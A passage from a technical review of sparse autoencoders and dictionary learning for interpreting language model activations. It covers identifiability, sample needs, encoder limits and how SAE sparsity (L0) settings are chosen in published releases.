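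Donoho and colleagues show how to do this in their 2013 paper on approximate message passing. Their decoder replaces soft thresholding of single features with a rule that keeps or discards a whole group according to its combined size. The threshold is again the worst-case error of the rule. For ten active groups of ten, this is about 400 dimensions, less than a third of the 1,310 for unstructured features. At a width of 4,096, about 120 groups can be active, or 1,200 features. These figures assume that the decoder is given the groups and that the groups do not overlap. Interpretability researchers would have to discover the groups along with the features, and groups of related features in text may well overlap.

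### Features with more than one dimension

Some properties, such as days and months, which lie on circles, may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues on language model representations that span several dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues on quantities that vary along curves. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that a model may place the days in a shared subspace because it needs their cyclic order, and that splitting such features into independent directions loses that order. No one knows how common these features are.

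A feature that occupies a plane is a group of two directions, so the formula for groups applies. With a million such features and a hundred active, a decoder that is given the planes needs about 1,690 dimensions. A decoder that treats the two axes of each plane as separate features has 200 active features out of two million, and needs about 2,620. Both figures are below 4,096. If the decoder is given the planes, the second dimension of each feature adds relatively little to the required width, because most of the width is needed to identify which features are active.

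The same circle can also be described as twelve features with one direction each. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* supports this description by showing that a network trained on correlated features can arrange the months in a circle. Under this description, only one feature is active for a given month, which lowers k. But neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, so their directions have an inner product of 0.87, which leaves a margin of only 0.13 in Wainwright's condition. For a quantity that varies continuously, a finer set of directions would bring the margin even closer to zero, and noise would easily cause the decoder to choose a neighbour of the right direction.

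Confusing two neighbouring points on a circle is a small error in estimating a position but a complete failure of support recovery. The number of active features also depends on how the dictionary represents them. A single month counts as one feature if each month has its own direction or if the circle's whole plane is one feature, but usually as two if the dictionary contains only the plane's two axes.

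## When the feature directions are unknown

An interpretability researcher has only a layer's activations and must estimate the feature directions from them, a task called *dictionary learning*. A dictionary is *identifiable* from a set of activations if every equally sparse and accurate explanation of them uses the same directions, apart from their order, sign and scale. The activations stay the same if a direction and its feature's values both change sign, or if the direction doubles in length and the values halve. Requiring directions of length one and non-negative values fixes the scale and sign, so only the order can differ.

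### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without matching the true features. In the running example, a dictionary of the 4,096 coordinate axes and their 4,096 negatives reproduces every activation exactly, with no negative coefficients. It would do so for any layer of that width in any network, so it contains no information about the features. But it uses about 4,096 active entries for a typical activation, which is why dictionary learning also requires sparsity.

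Even sparsity may not be enough to identify the true directions. If we rotate the three directions in the plane from the first section by the same angle, every point of the plane still lies between two neighbouring directions, so the rotated dictionary reproduces every activation exactly with at most two non-negative entries. It is as sparse as the true dictionary on inputs with two active features, and less sparse only on inputs with one, where it needs two entries. If the data contain no such single-feature inputs, reconstruction and sparsity cannot distinguish the true directions from the rotated ones, although a decoder given the true directions could recover every code.

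A dictionary can also be too sparse. If it has at least as many entries as there are training inputs, each input can have its own entry, and activating that entry alone reproduces the input perfectly. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, finds the same behaviour in the limit of very wide dictionaries. In this limit, minimising the usual objective, squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty, produces a separate entry for each direction that contains a data point.

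### How much data identifies a dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which the codes and the dictionary are both unique, along with bounds on the number of samples. When these conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data under the sparsity constraint has found the original dictionary.

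The argument for uniqueness is geometric. Inputs that share the same k active features lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With enough such inputs, another dictionary can represent each of them with k directions only if some k of its directions span that subspace. If two sets of k features have exactly one feature in common, their subspaces intersect in a line along that feature's direction.

Peng and colleagues prove a broader version that also covers alternative dictionaries of a different size. No exact dictionary can use fewer than k entries per input, and a dictionary with fewer than n entries must use at least 2k on some inputs. Their theorem requires inputs with varied values for every possible set of k features. The running example has about 10⁴⁴² such sets, and if features were active independently, no two tokens in any corpus would be likely to share all 100 active features. The theorem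 shows that the problem has a single right answer, but no real dataset meets its condition.

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) studies the usual sparse coding objective on random samples that contain noise and outliers. It proves that the objective very probably has a local minimum near the true dictionary if the outliers have little energy compared with the other data. The feature values must also be bounded and satisfy some conditions on their averages and variances. Because the result is local, training still has to start close enough to reach that minimum.

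Their theorem also limits the dictionary's *cumulative coherence*, the largest total overlap between one direction and k others. Such conditions generally require this total to be well below 1. In the running example, with random directions and a hundred active features, it is above 6. Gribonval and colleagues' estimate of the number of samples needed includes a factor of dn, about 4 billion here, though they note that the estimate could be improved.

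Typical cases may need far fewer samples than earlier estimates suggested. Sakata and Kabashima (2012) reached this conclusion in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning*, using methods from the physics of disordered systems. Their follow-up, *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013), estimates that an ideal learner needs a number of samples proportional to n, as long as k is below d. The calculation assumes a random dictionary and relies on the replica method, which is not rigorous.

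Counting unknowns gives the same growth rate. N inputs give dN activation values. The unknowns are d − 1 numbers for each direction and k feature values for each input, so N must be at least n(d − 1)/(d − k). In the running example, that is about 1.02 million inputs, with each feature active on about a hundred of them. Language models can produce billions of activations, so the average feature should have enough data. But the count leaves out how hard the directions are to find, and it assumes that all features are equally common.

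### Why rare features need the most data

Only inputs on which a feature is active contain information about its direction. Suppose we know which inputs those are and know every other feature. Subtracting the known part of each activation leaves the missing direction plus noise. If the feature has strength 1 and the noise has squared length 10, averaging m of these remainders leaves an error of squared length 10/m. Reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction then takes about 43 occurrences. If the other 99 active features are unknown too, they act as further noise, and the number of occurrences needed rises to about 460.

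In the running example, a feature of average frequency is active on one token in 10,000, so it occurs 460 times in 4.6 million tokens. A feature that is active on one token in a billion would need 460 billion tokens to occur as often. The task is even harder in practice because nobody knows in advance which inputs contain the feature.

The training objective also favors common features over rare ones. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 that is active on a share p of inputs raises the average squared error by about p. An SAE with a limited number of entries may therefore reduce its error more by adding a second entry for a common combination of features than by adding any entry for a rare feature.

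### Sparse autoencoders at extreme sparsity

The theorems above allow any method of inferring codes, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary together with a one-step encoder. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights for its encoder and dictionary. It minimises reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty. They assume that features are non-negative and active independently, and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product.

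They prove that, in the limit where inputs with more than one active feature become negligible, the true directions minimise the loss and the SAE returns the true codes. They also prove that this solution is unique up to order if the SAE has exactly n entries. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all interference, as in the first section's example.

The assumption about inner products limits how many features the theorem covers. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive inner products, so at a width of 4,096 the theorem covers at most 8,192 features. With a million random directions, about half of all inner products are positive, so a ReLU readout without a bias would give nonzero values to about 500,000 inactive features even when only one feature is active.

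For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues argue that the true directions are still optimal when they form opposite pairs or regular polygons, but that the SAE returns the wrong codes. In one example, the three directions in the plane have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. This is a poor illustration of a fault in SAEs because the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as the original values, so no decoder could recover the originals. Their other example, with two features in opposite directions, has the same problem.

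The claim that the true directions remain optimal is also false for these three directions if the SAE has four or more entries. When two equally strong features are active, the true directions reconstruct only half of the activation, while the two axes and their negatives reconstruct all of it. This happens because the loss does not reward sparsity, so it may not apply to SAEs that limit the number of active entries.

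Cui and colleagues propose a weighted reconstruction loss as a remedy. When directions overlap, errors in the code can cancel, so the ordinary loss doesn't penalize them. The weighted loss gives less weight to coordinates of h in which many features interfere. The true interference is unknown in a real model, so they used variance or semantic consistency as a proxy. They report more interpretable features in pretrained language and vision models. The method seems best suited to layers where some coordinates have much less interference than others, because reweighting has little effect if every direction is spread over all the coordinates.

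### Zero loss without the true features

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) allow the encoder and the dictionary to have separate weights, and replace the reconstruction loss with an approximation that counts only inputs with a single active feature. This loss is zero exactly when the SAE reproduces each feature direction when given that direction alone, and many SAEs can do this without having the true directions in their dictionaries. In one of their synthetic experiments with four features, the loss was close to zero even though the learned directions did not match the true ones.

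The axes and their negatives are another such solution. The result again depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. If the SAE can use only one entry for each of these inputs, that entry has to point in the feature's own direction.

The approximation is also very restrictive. The theorem bounds its error by k² times the largest possible squared error, where k is the average number of active features, so the bound is uninformative unless k is well below 1. It gives no useful limit on the error for a layer with a hundred active features, or for the benchmark Tang and colleagues built to test their theory, where ten are active on average.

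Training can also stop at a poor solution. Tang and colleagues describe two perpendicular features that share one entry, whose direction is halfway between them, while a second entry is never active. Changing only the encoder or only the dictionary brings no improvement as long as the same features activate the same entries. Tang and colleagues prove that such poor solutions exist for every way of grouping features that an encoder can produce. Hierarchies among features create more of them, such as an entry for dogs that responds to every breed except border collies, which have their own entry. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

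For some SAEs, the benchmark results were better than these theorems might suggest. The data had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs had 16,000 entries. A feature counted as recovered if some row of the encoder had an inner product above 0.95 with the feature's true direction. A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features. SAEs with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders (JumpReLU sets every value below a learned cut-off to zero) recovered none. The measure may understate their performance, because the encoder row that detects a feature need not point in the feature's direction.

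Tang and colleagues also fixed some entries to known directions, which they call feature anchoring. This raised the TopK figure for the remaining features to 88%. The benchmark has only 1.3 features per dimension, compared with 244 in the running example, so its results are weak evidence about heavier superposition.

### A training method with a recovery guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, changed the training algorithm instead. Each entry of an SAE has a bias that determines how often it is active. Their method adjusts these biases during training so that every entry is active, but only rarely. They prove that the method recovers all the features if each activation is a sparse, non-negative mixture of the feature directions and the data meet further statistical conditions. The number of features can exceed the width but may grow only polynomially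 with it.

They describe this as the first such proof for an SAE training algorithm, though it applies to a simplified version of the algorithm. For language models they developed a variant, Group Bias Adaptation, and tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the best alternatives in reconstruction at a given sparsity, and its features were more consistent between training runs than those of TopK SAEs. Consistency is a reasonable check when the true features are unknown, but a method can make the same mistake on every run.

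### Common features first

A theory for SAEs on real models has to allow for dictionaries with too few entries. Peng and colleagues show that small dictionaries can still recover some true features, starting with the most common. In their example, someone who often sees a tree by a sidewalk might coin a single word for the combination, but would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" can describe both scenes and are useful in more situations.

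Their theorem gives conditions under which a dictionary with m entries, fewer than the true number of features, recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times T(m). Here T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. The dictionary's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and the dictionary must satisfy a restricted isometry condition and use the true number of active features. In the data, no feature may be active every time another is.

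A frequency cannot exceed 1, so if the constant is 1 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing unless T(m) is at most 1. In the running example, the m most common features would have to account for at least 99 of the 100 active features. Peng and colleagues found that simulated dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, and they think the bound can be improved.

A test of the theory's predictions used two models that turn texts into vectors, one with 3,072 dimensions and one with 4,096. TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries were trained on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, where a match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Pairs of SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that does not use sparsity,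 the figure never exceeded 15%.

These results are evidence against SAE features being mostly arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the shared directions are the model's own features, because regularities in the data or the training method could also produce matches. Random-baseline tests address that possibility more directly. Two directions can also count as matching at a cosine of 0.7, when they are about 45 degrees apart.

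Two theoretical results about hierarchical features differ because they assume different objectives. Suppose that "French recipe" is active only when "French" is. Peng and colleagues predict that a large enough SAE has an entry for each. Dorrell proves that, under an ℓ1 penalty, an optimal dictionary never has a feature that is active only when another one is. As with "French legal text" in the previous section, an ℓ1 penalty favours a single entry for the combination, whereas a fixed limit on active entries allows two.

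Peng and colleagues' experiments, which used a fixed limit, fit their prediction. Recovery of features such as "starts with the letter a" fell as the SAE grew, then rose at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active entries as the largest, so choosing too low an L0 may have caused it.

Even if an SAE recovers both features of a hierarchy, their directions are ambiguous. We can subtract any multiple of the "French" direction from the "French recipe" direction and raise the value of "French" to compensate. This changes neither the activations nor the inputs on which each feature is active. For hierarchical features, Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee recovery of when the features are active, but make no claim about their directions.

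### The encoder's shortfall

An SAE can have the right directions and still return the wrong codes. Its encoder uses *amortisation*, which means learning one fixed function to compute every code instead of solving a new problem for each input. The resulting loss in accuracy is the *amortisation gap*. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

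O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual SAE encoder cannot recover every k-sparse code when k is at least 2 and there are more features than dimensions. The encoder starts with a linear map, so its n scores lie in a d-dimensional subspace. Applying a simple function to each score separately cannot turn that subspace into the full set of sparse codes. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a better decoder would succeed.

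The theorem does not give the size of the gap. In the running example, the earlier estimates for one-step readouts put it at about six errors per input, if all active features are equally strong.

O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders on synthetic data, mostly with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. Encoders with an extra layer needed little added computation and inferred the codes more accurately than the standard SAE encoder. On GPT-2, they also gave more interpretable features. The synthetic setting is unusually hard. With half as many dimensions as features, the ℓ1 transition is at about 38% of the number of dimensions, or 3.1 active features, so even ℓ1 minimisation with the true dictionary would often fail.

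### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to determine which of the two causes more damage. They generated activations from random dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active at values between 0 and 1. During training, one chosen feature appeared only with features from one half of the dictionary. At test time, it appeared with features from the other half. A classifier then predicted from the recovered code whether the chosen feature was above 0.5.

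They compared the following methods, along with a linear probe on the raw activations:

- **Oracle:** per-input sparse coding with the true dictionary. The solver was FISTA, a fast iterative algorithm for the LASSO.
- **Alternating dictionary learning:** FISTA finds codes with the current dictionary, an update improves the dictionary to fit those codes, and the two steps repeat.
- **SAEs:** several types, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK.
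- **Swapped encoder:** FISTA with a trained SAE's dictionary, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code.

To score the codes, they matched each true feature with one learned entry and averaged the correlations. A perfect code scores 1.

At every size, the oracle scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. With 100 features, the experiment used 47 dimensions and the ℓ1 formula requires only about 33, so the theory predicts success. Alternating learning also did well with up to about 500 features. At those sizes, its codes gave 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With 10,000 features, the score for alternating learning fell to about 0.3.

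Most SAEs scored between 0.15 and 0.4. Replacing their encoders with FISTA made little difference, and varying the sparsity penalty over three orders of magnitude did not help much either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The table gives their measurements of the learned directions and of the TopK encoder's selections.

| Measurement | 100 features | 5,000 features |
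|---|---|---|
| Cosine with true directions, alternating learning | above 0.9 | about 0.25 |
| Cosine with true directions, TopK SAE | 0.93 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| Share of the TopK SAE's active entries that are correct | 49% | 3% |

The paper reports conflicting cosines for the TopK SAE at larger sizes. They are low in the text and the table, but a figure caption puts them above 0.9 at every size.

A rough calculation for the running example shows why a better encoder cannot make up for a poor dictionary. If every learned direction has cosine c with the true one, and the errors are random, each feature's apparent strength falls from 1 to c. The part of h that the learned directions cannot explain has squared length of about 100(1 − c²). By the noise formulas in the previous section, sparse coding would detect nearly all the features at c = 0.7, about half at c = 0.5, and only a few at c = 0.25.

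The failure at large sizes may be due to too little training data rather than to the learning algorithms. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training inputs. With 10,000 features and ten active per input, each feature appears only about five times. A dictionary of that size could also give every training input its own entry, which would fit the data perfectly with one active entry per input instead of ten. A method that optimizes only for sparsity and accurate reconstruction should therefore not be expected to find the true dictionary from so little data.

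Barin-Pacela and colleagues did vary the amount of data, but only with 100 features. Alternating learning's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 inputs to 0.98 with 1,000, which fits the minimum of about 124 inputs given by the count of unknowns above. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse with more data. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain the SAEs' poor results when there are few features.

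### Dictionary or encoder?

The TopK SAE with 100 features is an exception to the conclusion about dictionaries. Its directions were nearly right, with a cosine of 0.93, yet only about half of its active entries were correct. With FISTA in place of its encoder, its dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. In an experiment that varied the amount of data, the complete SAE scored at most 0.45, even on familiar combinations. The figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that the encoder caused most of the error in this case, as we would expect from O'Neill and colleagues' argument.

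In one appendix, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the SAEs' low scores to the encoder. They increased the width until sparse recovery was easy, and the scores still did not rise above 0.5. But the experiment used complete SAEs, so a poor dictionary could equally explain the low scores.

The two explanations are also harder to separate than the swapping experiment suggests. Training fits an SAE's dictionary to the codes its encoder produces. If the encoder activates the wrong entries during training, the dictionary adapts to those errors, and installing a better decoder afterwards cannot undo them. Alternating learning, which used per-input sparse coding throughout training, found good directions for 100 features where ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did not. A weak encoder could therefore be one cause of the bad dictionary. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with encoders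 of different strength and comparing the directions they learn.

A stronger encoder can fail on new combinations of features. In a toy setting with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered the features almost perfectly on combinations it had seen in training, but it mapped a new combination onto the familiar ones. With per-input sparse coding, the combinations seen in training affect the result only through the dictionary.

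Current evidence suggests that replacing the encoder helps little when the learned directions are far from the true ones, because the dictionary limits recovery. When the directions are nearly right, the encoder can account for most of the remaining error. It is unclear which case applies to SAEs on language models, because nobody knows the true directions.

The experiments on language models are inconclusive. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on codes from two models and tested them on eight text classification datasets. The table gives the average accuracy.

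| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, 2,048 entries | Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, alternating learning beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations was less than 0.2 percentage points on both models, and on Pythia-70M that lead is about as large as the reported uncertainty. The results show that per-input sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 entries and loses less task-relevant information than this SAE. The comparison changes both the dictionary and the encoder, so it cannot show which one is responsible. The experiment also did not hold out any combinations of features for testing. High accuracy does not require the true directions, because a classifier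 can combine many wrong entries to reach the right label.

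## Measuring how sparse language model activations are

To apply the thresholds to a real layer, we need its width d, which is public for open models, and values for n and k, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually substitute an SAE's dictionary size for n and its L0 for k. But the person training the SAE chooses the dictionary size and either sets L0 directly or influences it.

### Why a low L0 does not show sparsity

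A TopK SAE that keeps 50 entries has an L0 of 50 on any data, including pure noise. Other encoders let L0 vary only a little more. A BatchTopK SAE fixes the average L0 over a batch of tokens. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained JumpReLU encoders with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active entries and a target.

Two SAE suites from the research group EleutherAI were trained with the same recipe, one on ten layers of a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and the other on the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. Because the recipe was identical, L0 cannot distinguish the trained model from the random copy. The dictionaries do differ, however. Borobia and colleagues calculated the mean squared interference between dictionary entries under the best linear readout. For the random copy, it was 0.4% to 0.7% above the theoretical minimum, and for the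 trained model it was at least 1% above. The learned directions therefore reflect something about the model.

Measures of reconstruction quality may not identify a single L0 either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B with the same dictionary size and amount of training data. It scores them on how well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions, where 1 means as well as from the original activations. An SAE with an L0 of 86 scored 0.984, and one with an L0 of 170 scored 0.987. Using L0 as the estimate of k would therefore give values that differ by about a factor of two for SAEs with nearly equal scores.

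A low L0 is evidence of sparsity only if the reconstruction is better than the same procedure would achieve on non-sparse data. Developers who release SAEs rarely make this comparison because they train them for other purposes.

### What developers have released

The table lists two recent releases, Google's Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The widths are those of the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

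| Release | Models | Width d | Dictionary entries | L0 setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, all layers | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 640 to 5,376 | 16,384 or 262,144 | 10 or 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2, four layers per model | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 640 to 5,376 | 16,384 to about 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
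| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 |

The L0 values are round numbers, and Gemma Scope 2 uses the same ones for a model with 270 million parameters as for one a hundred times larger. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead raises L0 in proportion to the width. We can't infer from either convention how k changes with model size.

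Dictionary size is just as much a choice. For Qwen3-1.7B, the Qwen Team used 32,768 entries, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used about 16,000 and 65,000 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The largest dictionaries are older and were built for proprietary models. *Llama Scope* (2024) lists sizes of 1, 4 and 34 million entries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and up to 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The 34-million-entry dictionary is about 260 times the size of the largest one in Qwen-Scope. That gap reflects budgets and aims at least as much as differences between the models.

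### Variance explained

The usual measure of reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that an SAE explains. In Gemma Scope 2, reconstruction improves as L0 or the dictionary size increases, so this measure gives no obvious point at which to stop increasing either.

It can also make a dictionary look much better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. An SAE can explain most of the variance by reproducing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is then about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share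 overall.

Their SAEs had four times as many entries as dimensions and an L0 of 64. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The gap is much smaller for Gemma Scope 2, where the fraction unexplained outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported fraction. A Gemma dictionary with a reported error of 10% therefore leaves about 21% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

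Across the models tested, 64 active entries left between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance unexplained. If any of that error consists of further features, k is above 64. The section on coverage claims addresses how much of the error consists of such features.

### Dead entries and very frequent ones

Some dictionary entries are *dead*, meaning they are never active. The number of living entries also depends heavily on training, so it isn't clearly a better estimate of n than the dictionary size. The Qwen Team added a loss term to revive dead entries, and almost none remained dead, including in its 65,536-entry dictionaries for Qwen3-8B. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which also mainly studies Qwen3-8B, 77.4% of the entries of a standard SAE were dead. Tripling the dictionary at the same L0 raised this to 89.4%, so the number of living entries grew by only about 40%.

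The Qwen Team filled a large dictionary for the same model using a different training method, which is evidence that the slow growth was not caused by the SAE running out of features to find. But a full dictionary doesn't show that the model has as many features as the dictionary has entries. *ScopeSAE* reports that over 97% of entries were in use on each of four models, but an entry only has to improve the reconstruction of some inputs to stay in use. It could be a duplicate or a combination of several features.

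Some entries, at the other extreme, are active on a large share of tokens. L0 is the sum of the entries' frequencies, so the average frequency is L0 divided by the dictionary size. For Qwen3-8B at an L0 of 100, the average entry is active on one token in 655. An entry active on a tenth of all tokens contributes as much to L0 as 65 average entries.

Very frequent entries may correspond to properties that aren't sparse. Delisle and Tan cite Sun and colleagues, who found pairs of frequent entries in the original Gemma Scope with opposite directions along the dominant axis of variance. Each pair seems to represent a single quantity that is always present and can be positive or negative. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that eliminated every entry with a frequency above 10%, because rarer entries tend to be easier to interpret. But if a layer does contain dense features,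 an SAE trained this way has to represent them with several rarer entries or leave them out. So the absence of frequent entries in the dictionary isn't evidence that the layer has no dense features.

### Variation between tokens

A decoder has to work on the tokens with the most active features, so the spread of k matters as well as its mean. If features were active independently, a layer with a mean of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 10, and nearly all tokens would have between 70 and 130 active features. Features that occur together widen the spread. The mean would also be 100 if nine tokens out of ten had 50 active features and the tenth had 550, well above the ℓ1 limit of 370 in the running example.

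The published L0 figures are means, and the encoders restrict how far individual tokens can depart from the mean. TopK allows no variation. The Gemma Scope 2 penalty, as McDougall and colleagues write it, discourages variation because it applies to each activation vector separately. BatchTopK is more informative because it sets a total number of active entries for a batch and can divide them unevenly among tokens. However, the number each token receives depends partly on the length of its activation vector, since longer vectors produce larger scores.

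The figures exclude some tokens. The Qwen Team removed activations of extreme length from its training data, most often those of the first token of a text. McDougall and colleagues left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text when they evaluated their SAEs.

### Comparing activations with data that are not sparse

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to test the sparsity assumption itself. They learned a dictionary with an ℓ1 penalty and estimated the codes with a greedy decoder, which repeatedly picks the entry with the largest inner product and subtracts its contribution. They then needed a way of counting active features that would not depend on tiny coefficients. The number of nonzero coefficients turned out to be unreliable, so they proposed two alternatives:

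- **Average coefficient norm:** the average sum of the coefficients, divided by the average size of the largest one. If all active features are equally strong, this equals k.
- **Normalised loss:** the same quantity plus a penalty for whatever the code fails to reconstruct.

Both measures give weak features less weight. In the earlier example, with 100 features of strength 1 and 2,000 of strength 0.1, the first measure would be 300 for a perfect code, while the number of active features is 2,100.

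Deng and colleagues checked the measures on synthetic activations with 256 dimensions and 1,024 features, whose strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The measures were accurate up to a value of about 20, which corresponds to 40 active features, and then levelled off. With a known dictionary and no noise, the ℓ1 limit at this size is about 68. The measures also separated sparse data from three controls:

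- Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction;
- Gaussian noise rescaled to have a few extremely long vectors;
- vectors whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 at random.

They then applied the normalised loss to small language models. The loss was far below that of Gaussian noise for the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) of BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2 models. It was also far below that of noise in every layer of four small BERT models, and lowest in the first and last layers. Wider embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the width.

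The activations differ from the controls, but sparsity is not the only possible reason. All three controls have equal variance in every direction, and real activations do not. For example, if the dictionary consisted of ten axes and their negatives, Gaussian noise confined to those ten dimensions would have an average coefficient norm of at most 10, even though all ten coordinates are active on every input. A fairer control would have the same variances and correlations as the layer's activations. The measures also become less reliable when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sums of many random directions start to resemble Gaussian noise. The synthetic tests used four or eight features per dimension, compared with 244 in the running example.

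Delisle and Tan partly allow for unequal variance by comparing their SAEs with principal component analysis, which describes activations with perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible. With 64 active entries, the SAEs reconstructed the variance outside the main direction better than either the first 64 principal components or an adaptive version of the method with 64 components. If a layer merely had most of its variance in a few dozen directions, principal components would do just as well. However, the SAEs had four times as many directions to choose from, which helps even when data are not sparse.

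For GPT-2, the SAEs had 3,072 entries and explained about 86% of the variance outside the main direction. If the activations were Gaussian with equal variance in all 768 dimensions, counting the possible sets of 64 entries shows that no dictionary of this size could explain more than about 70% on average. GPT-2's activations are therefore easier to compress than such Gaussian noise. Sparse features, unequal variances, or both could explain the difference. Training the same SAE on Gaussian data with the layer's covariance would help separate the two explanations.

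### What goes wrong when L0 is wrong

Although a trainer can choose any L0, the toy SAE in the first section learned the right directions only when its L0 matched k. In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso explain why and use the effect to look for the right L0 for SAEs trained on language models.

Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1. On 40% of inputs only the first is active, on another 40% both are, and on the rest neither is. An SAE has two entries but may use only one at a time. If the entries match the true directions, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the first entry towards the second feature, in proportions of 60 to 40, makes the reconstruction slightly wrong on every nonzero input but lowers the average error to 0.154. Keeping the first entry on the first feature and pointing the second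 at the sum of both features would remove the error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for perpendicular features and an SAE that uses the same weights for its encoder and dictionary. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, the true directions are not a local minimum of the loss. In one toy model, they started training from the true directions with L0 set to 1.8 instead of 2, which was enough to corrupt the dictionary. Each entry absorbed part of the features that tend to occur with its own, and a negative part of those that tend not to, so an entry for French poetry might include a negative multiple of the Harry Potter direction.

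The errors improve reconstruction, so a researcher who compares SAEs by reconstruction, as is usual, can discard the correct dictionary. In the toy model from the first section, where 11 features are active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had a squared error of 4.88.

One way to find a better L0 without knowing the true features is to measure the average overlap between pairs of dictionary entries, ignoring signs. This average rises when many entries have absorbed part of the same common feature. In toy models, including one with 50 features in 40 dimensions, it was lowest at or near the true L0.

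They applied the method to SAEs with 32,768 entries. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. On a benchmark of over 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few SAE entries also performed best near the L0 where the overlap began to rise. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and every L0 in the table of releases above is below 200.

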